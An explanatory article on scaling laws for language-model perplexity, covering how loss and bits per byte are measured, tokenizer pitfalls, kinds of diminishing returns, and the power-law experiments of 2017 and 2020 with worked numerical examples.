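# Scaling laws for language-model perplexity: growing data and model size together, and where returns diminish

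## What perplexity measures, and three ways returns can diminish

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a passage continues by giving a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT start out as these predictors, and further training turns them into assistants. Scaling laws are empirical formulas that relate the prediction error to the size of the model, the amount of training text and the amount of computation. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion adjustable numbers and found that the error fell along a smooth curve over the whole range. The philosopher Toby Ord recounts in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that this regularity persuaded people such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei to bet on making models larger.

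Perplexity is the usual measure of the error. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt perplexity as a common metric and base shared safety standards on it.

### From probabilities to perplexity

Before a model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens in their experiments. At each position, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one.

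To grade the model, a researcher takes a text that someone has already written and looks up, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the procedure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose the tokenizer makes one token of each word, and the model gives them these (invented) probabilities:

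| Token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| like | 0.40 | 0.916 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 |

The logarithms sum to 10.127, and their average over the four tokens is 2.532. This average is the loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, here about 12.6, so the model did roughly as well as a guesser choosing among 12.6 equally likely tokens at every step. Lower is better for both. A model that gave probability 1 to every correct token would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Neither has an upper limit, because the loss on a token grows without bound as the probability of the correct token nears zero. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the contrived example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity however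 capable it is otherwise.

The same sum has a second meaning. With logarithms to base 2 in place of natural ones, the total for the sentence comes to 14.6 bits, and Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains that this is the smallest number of bits that can store the text losslessly for anyone who has the model. Practical coding methods get within a couple of bits of that minimum on long texts. So a better predictor is a better compressor, and it makes sense to state the score per unit of stored text. The sentence takes up 23 bytes, one for each letter and space, which gives 14.6 / 23 = 0.64 bits per byte, against 8 for the uncompressed text. The general conversion is

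bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × loss / ln 2.

Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2020) counted 0.29335 GPT-2 tokens per byte in *The Pile*, an 825-gibibyte collection of English text. A loss of 2.0 nats per token on this text therefore equals about 0.85 bits per byte.

### Why two losses may not compare

Now suppose a different tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and its model gives the pieces probabilities of 0.025 and 0.8. Their product is 0.02, so the whole sentence has the same probability as before. The total loss is still 10.127, but it is now averaged over five tokens. The loss per token drops to 2.025 and the perplexity from 12.6 to 7.6, even though the model predicts the sentence no better. Bits per byte stays at 0.64.

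Vocabulary size also affects per-token loss. An untrained model spreads its probability about evenly over the vocabulary, so its loss is about the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size: 10.8 for 50,257 tokens and 12.2 for 200,000. Among untrained models, the one with the smallest vocabulary therefore gets the best per-token score, as *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) points out. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark for language models, accordingly recommends using one vocabulary for every model or, failing that, comparing in bits per byte. Many researchers treat bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) classes it as tokenization-agnostic, and *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses it to compare models across tokenizations on 18,523 held-out documents.

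Schaeffer and Koyejo show that this is too generous. Bits per byte is the product of tokens per byte, which falls as the vocabulary grows, and bits per token, which rises, and the two changes do not cancel. Among untrained models on English web text, the score is lowest at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Untrained models using two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000, differ by 0.88 bits per byte. That gap is large, but it is little guide to the size of the bias between trained models. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no metric can rank only the true distribution best, give identical predictions identical scores, and tie all untrained models. Bits per byte does not tie all untrained models. It is the right score for how well a tokenizer and a model together compress a text, but a somewhat distorted one for how much the model has learned. The cautious rule, given in *Block-Recurrent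 Transformers* (2022), is to count the tokenizer as part of the model and compare only models that share one.

This problem may affect a chart OpenAI has published showing the loss of 13 of its models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the test data as a fixed held-out dataset from OpenAI's own code. But OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes a concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that the chart may not correct for the switch.

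Perplexities measured on different test texts also aren't comparable, because some kinds of writing are more predictable than others. Gao and colleagues warn against using raw perplexity to judge whether a model handles, for example, legal opinions better than patents, since the texts differ in entropy, the amount of unpredictability they contain. Even on the same text, perplexity depends on the scoring procedure. Gao and colleagues scored each document separately, whereas common practice is to run all the documents together. A document too long for the model has to be split into chunks, and the model must predict the first tokens of each chunk with little or no preceding text.

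Unpredictability also explains why no model can reach a loss of zero. After "I really like", some people write "chocolate" and others write "tea" or "you". If 2 percent write "chocolate", the ideal predictor gives it a probability of 2 percent and has a loss of 3.9 each time it appears. On a record of fair coin tosses, a model of any size would have an average loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69, per toss. The irreducible loss is the part that no amount of data or parameters would remove. Its value for English has long been disputed.

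### Parameters, data and compute

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it. Those numbers are its parameters, and their count is the model size, *N*. Training starts from random values and runs through a body of text, nudging the parameters after each batch so that the tokens that actually occurred become more probable. The number of tokens in that body of text is the dataset size, *D*. (Kaplan and colleagues leave the parameters that encode the vocabulary and token positions out of *N*, because the curves come out cleaner without them.)

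Training compute, *C*, is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that each token takes about 2*N* operations to produce a prediction (one multiplication and one addition per parameter) and 4*N* to work out how to adjust the parameters, or 6*N* in total. For a single pass through the data, *C* ≈ 6*ND*, so a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A second pass through the same text doubles *C* but leaves *D* unchanged.

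The loss that matters here is the loss on held-out data, text kept out of training, because a model could score well on its training text by memorizing it. A model that is large relative to its data will memorize some of it, and beyond a certain point its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on new text rises. This is called overfitting, and the usual defense is to stop training when the held-out loss stops improving. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens for testing. Gao and colleagues set aside 0.1 percent of their collection for testing and another 0.1 percent for validation, each more than a gibibyte, but they caution that some documents may appear in both the training and held-out data. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data of commercial models, but they can test on text written after training ended, as Ivanov did.

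### What a power law looks like

A power law is a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor. For the loss *L* and some measure of scale *x* it reads

*L* = *A* × *x*^(−*a*).

Here *A* sets the height of the curve and the exponent *a* sets its steepness. With the invented values *A* = 4 and *a* = 0.1, every tenfold increase in scale multiplies the loss by about 0.79:

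| Scale | Loss | Base-10 logarithm of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.18 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.52 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 1.59 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 1.26 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On ordinary axes, the returns look dismal. Two thirds of the total improvement happens in the first thousandth of the chart's width, so the curve drops steeply at the left edge and is almost flat after that. On logarithmic axes, where each step along an axis stands for a multiplication, the same numbers form a straight line, because the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.10 with every tenfold increase along the horizontal axis. Both charts are accurate, but Ord objects that the straight line makes the returns look better than they are. Chart software crops the axes so that the line runs from corner to corner, so readers can judge its slope only from the numbers on the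 axes.

### Three senses of "diminishing returns"

People who disagree about whether scaling has hit diminishing returns often mean different things by the phrase. Here, a "return" is a reduction in held-out loss. Whether that reduction makes a model more useful or more profitable is a separate question, and Ord himself allows that the financial returns could grow much faster than the technical ones.

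Even when a power law holds exactly, each equal cut in loss takes a larger multiple of scale than the one before. This is the *rising price*. In the table above, cutting the loss from 4 to 3 takes an 18-fold increase in scale, from 3 to 2 a further 58-fold, and from 2 to 1 a further 1,024-fold. Real curves require larger increases than this invented one. By the fit of Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Ord calls this "extreme diminishing returns". By his account, enthusiasts knew this, but they also saw that training runs were still tiny next to what a large company could afford.

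The *bottleneck* appears when only model size or only data grows. Suppose the loss is an irreducible 1, plus a part that depends on model size and a part that depends on data. The model-size part starts at 2 and halves with every tenfold increase in model size, and the data part does the same with data.

| Model size | Data | Compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 3.50 |
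| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.00 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 3.13 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.00 |

With the data fixed, no model gets below 3, however large it is, because it becomes data-limited. If the model size is fixed instead, adding data eventually leaves the model size-limited. Kaplan and colleagues call this situation a "regime of diminishing returns", and in their experiments the loss kept improving predictably as long as model size and data grew together. The bottleneck comes from how the compute is split between model size and data, so splitting the same compute differently can relieve it.

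The *bend* is a flattening of the curve on logarithmic axes, even though model size and data are growing together. An irreducible loss, or floor, can produce a bend alone. If 1 is added to every loss in the power-law table, the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.078 over the first tenfold step but only by 0.053 over the sixth, although the reducible part still follows the same power law. Ord observes that the compute curve in a later study, known as Chinchilla, is "not quite a straight line" and infers that scaling is even worse than a power law, but a floor of this kind may fully explain the curve. The more alarming possibility is a loss higher than the fitted formula predicted, even with the floor included. The essayist Gwern Branwen considers something close to this the only sense of "diminishing returns" worth arguing about. In *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, he says the phrase properly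 means doing worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws.

A claim that scaling is, or is not, hitting diminishing returns therefore means little until its author says which of these kinds is meant. Gao and colleagues plotted the scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3 models against their size and saw "a clear scaling law without diminishing returns". Ord saw diminishing returns in the same sort of line. The two views are consistent, because Gao and colleagues were denying a bend, while Ord was describing the growing amount of resources needed for each further gain. Raschka's verdict that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, "is not plateauing" is harder to classify. He bases it on OpenAI's published losses, which OpenAI plotted against dates. Between dates, the company could change its models' size, their data and its training methods all at once, so a falling line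 on that chart is compatible with growing resource needs, a bottleneck or even a bend. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis.

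## Early experiments on the One Billion Word benchmark

Controlled experiments avoid the problem with OpenAI's chart because researchers train many models on one fixed text and change only a few things at a time. From 2013 until about the end of the decade, the usual text for large language models was the One Billion Word benchmark. Researchers found a power law for loss on it in 2017, well before Kaplan and colleagues published theirs.

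### News sentences in random order

Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, built the collection from English news that the organizers of a 2011 machine-translation workshop put online. Deleting duplicate sentences left 829 million of about 2.9 billion words. The vocabulary consists of the 793,471 words that occur at least three times, and a single marker replaces rarer words. The team shuffled the sentences, split the collection into 100 parts, set one part aside and took a test set of 159,658 words from it. Models on this benchmark predict whole words, so their perplexities are not comparable to the per-token figures of later models.

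The standard tool in 2013 was the n-gram model, which counts how often each short sequence of words occurs in the training text and predicts from those counts. The best one used sequences of up to five words, had 1.76 billion parameters, and reached a perplexity of 67.6 after three hours of training on 100 processors. Cutting its table from 1.1 billion sequences to 15 million raised perplexity to 243.2.

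The best single model combined a recurrent neural network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory, with a table of features for sequences of up to nine words. Perplexity was 58.3 with 256 units in the network, 54.5 with 512 and 51.3 with 1,024. All three versions had about 20 billion parameters, so nearly all the parameters must have been in the table. A weighted mixture of models reached a perplexity of 43.8, 35 percent below the five-word model's, but its loss was only 10 percent lower (3.78 against 4.21). The power laws on this benchmark concern the loss, in which such improvements look smaller.

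### How much of the record came from size

By 2016 the record perplexity for a single model had fallen from 51.3 to 30.0. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016) reported the new record, set by a model with one twentieth as many parameters as the previous record holder. That comparison is misleading as evidence against scale, because most of the parameters in an LSTM (long short-term memory network, a kind of recurrent network that holds on to information for longer) on this benchmark are in tables with a row for each of the 793,471 words. In the model that set the record, one such table accounted for 820 million of the 1.04 billion parameters.

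A later paper from the same company, by Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, lists the parameters outside the word tables, and with those numbers the pattern is plain:

| LSTM | Parameters outside the word tables | Perplexity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 units | 2.4 million | 54.1 | 3.99 |
| 1,024 units | 4.7 million | 48.2 | 3.88 |
| 2,048 units | 9.4 million | 43.7 | 3.78 |
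| 8,192 units, two layers | 151 million | 30.6 | 3.42 |

Each doubling of the network's size cut the loss by 2 to 3 percent over a 63-fold range. The smallest LSTM did worse than the 2013 record, and the new architecture beat that record only at larger sizes. Under the heading "Size Matters," Jozefowicz and colleagues reported that their best models were the largest that fit into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU). The best results took three weeks on 32 GPUs.

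The models in the table differ in more than size. The largest also had a second layer and more dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from memorizing the text. Dropout lowered the perplexity of a single-layer LSTM with 8,192 units from 37.9 to 32.2 without changing its size. The last step, from 30.6 to 30.0, came from replacing the input word table with a small network that processes each word's spelling, which made the model smaller. Averaging ten LSTMs with a model based on word counts brought the perplexity down to 23.7, but that gain came from combining models and took roughly ten times the computation.

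Shazeer and colleagues ran a cleaner test of size. Between two LSTM layers they placed a large set of small networks, called experts, and a gate that picks four of them for each word. Adding experts adds parameters but almost no arithmetic, because only four ever run at once. All the models in this series did between 8 and 9 million multiplications per word and made ten passes through the benchmark:

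| Experts | Parameters outside the word tables | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 million | 45.0 |
| 32 | 38 million | 39.7 |
| 256 | 273 million | 35.7 |
| 1,024 | 1.08 billion | 34.6 |
| 4,096 | 4.30 billion | 34.1 |

Growing the model from 8 to 38 million parameters cut the loss by 3.3 percent, while the last fourfold increase cut it by 0.4 percent. The team described this as diminishing returns beyond about a billion parameters, and guessed that the models had become data-limited because the benchmark was too small.

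They tested this by training similar models on about 100 billion words from Google's internal news collection. After 10 billion words, models with 17 billion and 69 billion parameters both had a perplexity of 38.2. After 100 billion words, the larger model had the lower perplexity, 28.9 against 29.7. More text had raised the model size at which extra parameters stopped helping, as the bottleneck explanation predicts. However, each model read the text only once, so more data also meant more training steps. The largest model, with 138 billion parameters, also did worse than the 69-billion-parameter model at both points, which the team attributed to using too small a fraction of its experts.

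Their best perplexity on the benchmark itself was 28.0, compared with 34.7 for the largest LSTM after the same ten passes through the data. Their model did about as much arithmetic per word as the LSTM but had 29 times as many parameters outside the word tables. Most of the progress of 2016 and 2017 therefore came with larger networks, but the training recipe varied in all of these comparisons, while the amount of benchmark text stayed the same. The comparisons can show how much extra parameters help on a given text, but not how quickly the loss falls as the data grows.

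### The 2017 power laws

According to the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), Banko and Brill found in 2001, before neural networks became dominant, that programs for choosing between easily confused words made fewer errors as their training text grew, following a power law. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu, extended the idea to neural networks for translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

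For word-level language modeling, they cut the benchmark's vocabulary to the 10,000 most frequent words to reduce computation. Their losses can't be compared with the records above because a single token replaces every less common word. They split off random shards ranging from 0.1 percent to 40 percent of the text, each about twice the size of the one before. For each shard, they trained models of many sizes without dropout and kept the one with the lowest loss on a validation set common to all shards. Plotting these lowest losses against the amount of data shows how the best loss changes when model size is free to vary.

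The experiments covered two kinds of recurrent network. One was an LSTM with two or four layers, and the other was a recurrent highway network, which passes each word through several successive sublayers (here five) before moving on to the next. For both kinds, the loss fell as a power law of the number of training words, with an exponent of −0.0656, give or take 1 percent. The paper's summary table gives −0.066 for the LSTMs and −0.070 for the highway networks. Going from two layers to four raised the LSTM's loss by about 1.5 percent at every data size without changing the exponent.

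The best model size also followed a power law. For the two-layer LSTMs and the highway networks, it grew roughly as the amount of data to the power 0.69, so ten times the text required about five times the parameters. For the four-layer LSTMs it grew faster, with an exponent of 0.78. These exponents describe the size that gave the lowest loss on a given amount of text, when only the model's limited size kept it from overfitting. They don't apply to the problem of how best to use a fixed amount of computation, which has a different answer.

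Models that predict one character at a time behaved much the same. Hestness and colleagues trained highway networks with ten sublayers on 0.01 to 4 percent of the benchmark, using 98 letters and symbols. The exponent was −0.0936 with one optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and −0.0954 with another, called Adam. Adam lowered the whole curve by about 5 percent. Because the curve is so shallow, the other optimizer would need about 1.7 times as much text to match it. But the Adam models also needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters, and their best size grew faster with the data (an exponent of 0.92, against 0.78).

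Hestness and colleagues concluded that better architectures and optimizers move the line down without making it steeper. For language, they tested only a handful of recurrent designs, so this is a pattern in their data and not a law. The pattern also held in the other fields they tested, with slopes that varied by field: −0.128 for translation and about −0.3 for speech and images. Language modeling had the shallowest slopes. Statistical theory at the time predicted −0.5 or −1, and the team could not explain the gap.

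### What an exponent of −0.0656 costs

To halve the loss, the data must grow by a factor *k* that satisfies

*k*^(−0.0656) = 1/2, so *k* = 2^(1/0.0656) ≈ 39,000.

Halving the loss takes about 39,000 times as much text and, by the rule for model size, about 1,500 times as many parameters. If the number of passes through the text stays the same, that requires nearly 60 million times the computation. Doubling the data cuts the loss by only 4.4 percent, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 14 percent.

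The figure of 39,000 is sensitive to small errors in the exponent. Changing the exponent by the stated 1 percent moves the figure to about 35,000 or 43,000, and using the highway networks' exponent of −0.070 gives 20,000. The experiment also covered only a 400-fold range of data, over which the loss fell by about a third. Estimates beyond that range are extrapolations and call for caution.

When word models began to do worse than the power law predicted at 10 percent of the benchmark, and character models at 2 percent, Hestness and colleagues treated this as a sign of poor settings and searched harder for good ones. Larger batches and learning rates usually closed much of the gap, and the tuned models ended up on the line or just above it. The team was probably right, since large models are harder to train. But they tuned hardest where results departed from the power law, so they would have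 mistaken a real, slight bend in the curve for a tuning problem.

The irreducible loss is the other reason. Hestness and colleagues sketched a typical learning curve with three regions. With very little data, a model does no better than guessing. Next, in the power-law region, each further example helps by a predictable amount. Eventually the curve flattens in the region of irreducible error, which is partly due to mistakes in the data. They saw the first region in image recognition, where models trained on fewer than about 25 pictures per category did little better than random guessing. They reached the last region only in toy problems, not in any real application.

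The power law fitted to the word-level results has no term for irreducible loss, but the range of data is too narrow to rule one out. If 1 nat per word were irreducible, a curve with that floor could match the fitted line at both ends of the tested range and differ from it by only 0.6 percent in the middle, which is less than the difference between the two-layer and four-layer LSTMs. On that curve, halving the loss of a model trained on the whole benchmark would take nearly 2 million times as much text, instead of the 39,000 times implied by the fitted power law.

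Halving the loss may not be possible. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019), in *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, used the same fit, *L* = 13.0 × *D*^(−0.066), to work out what it would take to lower the loss from 3.37 nats per word, the best at the time, to 2.48, a target near estimated lower bounds on the entropy of English. Half of 3.37 is 1.69, well below that target. The target corresponds to a perplexity of about 12, which an earlier study also estimated for humans on this benchmark. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) criticizes the method behind the human estimate, so the target is at best a rough guide to the lowest achievable loss.

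Even the more modest goal looked remote in 2019. The projection called for 100 times the data and 23 times the parameters, or 77 billion words and 23.8 billion parameters. One pass through that text would have taken a single accelerator chip of the time about 84 years, without improving the algorithm or splitting the work across machines. OpenAI's GPT-3 passed the projected model size in 2020, with 175 billion parameters. It was a transformer, the architecture that had by then displaced recurrent networks, and OpenAI did not report its score on the benchmark, so GPT-3 does not show whether the 2019 projection was right.

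### Why researchers stopped using the benchmark

The benchmark's sentences are shuffled, so the sentence before any given one comes from an unrelated story. This removes context that would make a sentence in the middle of a news story easier to predict. Chelba and colleagues warned from the start that the benchmark was not useful for studying models that rely on long context. That limitation excluded few models in 2013, but by 2019 it excluded the most important ones.

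In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages and tested it on eight existing benchmarks without further training. It beat the best published results on all but the One Billion Word benchmark. As the model grew from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, its perplexity there fell from 75.2 to 55.7, 44.6 and then 42.2, but the best published result was 21.8. The smallest GPT-2 had a higher perplexity than the five-word counting model of 2013.

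Radford and colleagues attributed GPT-2's weak result to the benchmark's shuffled sentences and to its size, since it was the largest of the eight they tested and gave models trained directly on it plenty to learn from. The comparison is uneven in any case, because the top-ranked models had trained on nearly 800 million words of the same news in the same unusual format, and GPT-2 had not.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI did not test GPT-3 on the One Billion Word benchmark because a high fraction of it was already in the training set. OpenAI used the Penn Treebank instead, a small dataset older than the modern internet, and GPT-3 set a record perplexity of 20.5 on it.

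The benchmark's text, news from 2011, was also getting old. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) trained three identical 128-million-parameter models on web pages collected in 2013, 2016 and 2020. The later the pages, the worse the model did on the benchmark, which thus penalizes more current knowledge of the world. Citations of the benchmark were already falling by 2021, though many researchers still used it.

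These objections do not all apply to the 2017 power laws. Ngo and colleagues accept the benchmark as a test of how well a model learns one fixed kind of text, and Hestness and colleagues used it that way, training and testing on random samples of the same collection. Stale news and overlap with web data therefore do not affect the exponent Hestness and colleagues measured. But because the benchmark's sentences are shuffled, the exponent describes only how well recurrent networks learn to predict words within a single sentence. The experiment does not show whether the slope would be the same for whole documents.

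The power laws on this benchmark come from the 2017 study, which people often confuse with the better-known 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers on WebText2 instead of the benchmark. WebText2 is an enlarged version of the web dataset used to train GPT-2, and it keeps documents whole.

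## The 2020 experiments that varied model size and data together

Hestness and colleagues had used the best model size for each amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues varied model size and data independently, so they could fit a single formula in which either quantity can limit how low the loss goes, and estimate by how much.

### The training runs

The team built its training collection, WebText2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to up to October 2018. They kept only links with a score of at least three, a rough sign that readers had found the page interesting. That left 20.3 million documents, or 16.2 billion words. The models read this text in stretches of 1,024 tokens, about 730 words, which gave them far more context than one news sentence. LSTMs trained on the same text predicted tokens near the start of a stretch as well as the transformers did, but fell behind on later ones.

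The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the training sets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. A standard run made 250,000 parameter updates and processed 131 billion tokens, nearly six passes through the full collection. Training on a small subset for that long would repeat the same text thousands of times, so the team stopped each of those runs when the test loss stopped falling. Those runs also used 10 percent dropout.

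A model can be described by its size *N* alone only if its shape matters little, which the team checked. Across a wide range of shapes, the loss at a fixed size varied by only a few percent. For example, a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model of about the same size.

The team also tested the models on text from other sources: two collections of books, English Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a broad sample of the web. On all of them the loss fell with model size at nearly the same rate as on WebText2, from a slightly higher level. A model's loss on WebText2 was enough to predict its loss on the other collections, regardless of its depth or how long it had trained. One 12-layer model did overfit one of the book collections, which surprised the team. These results suggest that the trend isn't specific to the kind of pages Reddit users like. The team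 did not test on program code or text in other languages.

### The price of a 10 percent cut

The team fitted a separate power law for each of the three quantities, trying each time to keep the other two from limiting the loss. For model size, they trained on the full collection until the loss had nearly stopped falling. For data, they trained one 36-layer transformer, with about 700 million parameters, on subsets of different sizes. For compute, they took the lowest loss that any model had reached with each amount of compute. They measured compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

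| Quantity | Fitted loss | Increase needed to cut the loss by 10% | Increase needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076 | 4.0 times | 9,100 times |
| Data | (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095 | 3.0 times | 1,500 times |
| Compute | (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050 | 8.2 times | 1 million times |

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that power laws bring diminishing returns with increasing scale, meaning that each further equal reduction in loss takes a larger increase in model size, data or compute. They found that all three trends stayed straight on logarithmic axes, and that a power law fitted the points better than a logarithm did.

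Compute costs more than model size because a larger model also needs more training. The team found that the loss of a model during training follows roughly

*L* = (6.5 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.077 + (2,100 / *S*)^0.76,

where *S* is the number of parameter updates, adjusted for the size of the batches. A batch is the text a model processes between two updates. The first term is the loss the model would reach with unlimited training, and the second is what further training would still remove. To cut the loss by 10 percent, both terms have to shrink by 10 percent, which takes about 4.0 times the parameters and 1.15 times the updates. The batches have to grow as well, by a factor of 1.65, because the most economical batch size rises as the loss falls. Multiplied together, that is 7.6 times the compute, close to the 8.2 in the table. More than two thirds of the increase, on a logarithmic scale, comes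 from model size.

The data law has the steepest slope and the weakest support. It comes from a single model and spans a little over two orders of magnitude, compared with six for model size and eight for compute. By the size law, a model with 700 million parameters cannot get below a loss of about 2.44 even with unlimited text, yet the data law gives 2.10 for the full collection. Past about 4.5 billion tokens, the data law therefore presumably describes what a larger model would do, which the team did not test in this series. Their joint fit, which uses runs at many sizes, gives a data exponent of 0.103. With that exponent, halving the loss takes about 840 times the data instead of 1,500.

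The 2017 exponent for data was −0.0656, which implied 39,000 times the text for the same halving. The two studies differ in architecture, context and kind of text, so it isn't possible to say which difference made the 2020 slope steeper. Tokenization is an unlikely cause if, as the 2020 team assumed, it multiplies all losses by about the same factor, because that would shift the line without changing its slope.

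### One formula for size and data

The separate laws describe extremes, in which one quantity is scarce and the others are plentiful. For everything in between, Kaplan and colleagues proposed

*L*(*N*, *D*) = [ (*N*c / *N*)^(*α*N / *α*D) + *D*c / *D* ]^(*α*D).

The first term in the brackets measures the shortage of parameters and shrinks as the model grows, while the second does the same for data as the dataset grows. The outer exponent converts their sum into a loss. Because that exponent is only about 0.1, the sum has to fall tenfold to lower the loss by 21 percent. The constants *N*c and *D*c set the scale of each term. They look like a number of parameters and a number of tokens, but they have no meaning of their own because they change with the tokenizer.

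The team chose this form on three grounds:

- A change of vocabulary should multiply the loss by a constant, so the formula has to allow for that. Here a change in *N*c and *D*c takes care of it.
- With unlimited data, the formula has to reduce to the size law. The second term vanishes, the two exponents combine to *α*N, and what remains is (*N*c / *N*)^(*α*N). With unlimited parameters it reduces to the data law in the same way.
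- When data is plentiful, the penalty for having a finite amount should shrink in proportion to 1/*D*, as the statistical noise in a sample does. This is why *D* appears in the brackets without an exponent and *N* has one.

The third reason is the weakest, as the team admitted. A formula that treats *N* and *D* alike would also have met the other two conditions, but it would have needed one more adjustable constant. The team's main argument for their own version was that it fitted the results. It fitted well except on the smallest datasets, of about 20 million tokens, where one pass through the text takes only 40 updates.

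The formula also shows how much text a larger model needs. What matters is the data term relative to the size term, and that ratio is proportional to *N*^0.74 / *D*. If the ratio stays the same, the percentage penalty for limited data stays the same too. Since 8^0.74 is about 4.7, a model 8 times as large needs roughly 5 times the data. Repeated runs of the same model differed by about 0.02 in loss, and the team worked out that keeping the penalty within that noise takes at least

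*D* ≈ 5,000 × *N*^0.74

tokens. For a billion parameters this comes to 23 billion tokens, almost exactly the size of WebText2. The rule concerns overfitting only. How to divide a compute budget is a different problem, and later experiments corrected the team's advice on it.

### A worked example

The joint fit gave *α*N = 0.076, *α*D = 0.103, *N*c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and *D*c = 1.8 × 10¹³.

1. The parameter ratio is 6.4 × 10¹³ / 10⁹ = 64,000. Its exponent is 0.076 / 0.103 = 0.738, and 64,000^0.738 ≈ 3,518.
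2. The data term is 1.8 × 10¹³ / (2.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 818.
3. The sum is 4,336, and 4,336^0.103 ≈ 2.37.

The same steps give the other rows:

| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 3,518 | 818 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 1 billion | 220 billion | 3,518 | 82 | 2.32 | 10.2 |
| 10 billion | 22 billion | 643 | 818 | 2.12 | 8.3 |
| 10 billion | 220 billion | 643 | 82 | 1.97 | 7.2 |
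| 100 billion | 22 billion | 118 | 818 | 2.02 | 7.6 |

The starting model is limited mostly by its size. Ten times the data removes 736 of its 4,336 units of shortage and lowers the loss by 0.045, only about twice the difference between repeated runs. Ten times the parameters removes 2,875 units and lowers the loss by 0.25. The larger model is then more short of data than of parameters, so another tenfold increase in size alone lowers the loss by only 0.10. With the data fixed at 22 billion tokens, no increase in size can bring the loss below 818^0.103, which is just under 2.0. The size and data terms are equal at about 7 billion parameters, which is roughly where data replaces model size as the main limit.

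Increasing model size and data tenfold together lowers the loss by 0.40, more than the combined 0.30 from increasing each separately. When only one is increased, a shortage of the other limits the gain.

Only the first row lies within the range of the experiments. The others are forecasts from the fitted formula, because they use models or datasets several times larger than any the team used.

### Where the lines must bend

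Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their data but said that the trend must eventually flatten, because a pure power law approaches a loss of zero and text is partly unpredictable.

Their laws also contradict each other at larger scales. The compute law assumes that each budget goes to the best combination of model size and training text, and in the team's fits the text in that combination grows by a factor of only 1.8 for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the lowest loss the data law allows falls with compute at an exponent of about 0.03, while the loss predicted by the compute law falls faster, at 0.050. Beyond some amount of compute, the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows.

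The team estimated that the crossing occurs at around 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, with 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7, but warned that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Using the rounded constants they published gives a crossing nearer 10⁵ petaflop/s-days and a loss of 1.5, a difference in compute about as large as they had warned of. They also conjectured that a model at the crossing would have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 an estimate of the irreducible loss per token. The crossing arises because data grows slowly in their recipe, and a recipe that used more text would move it.

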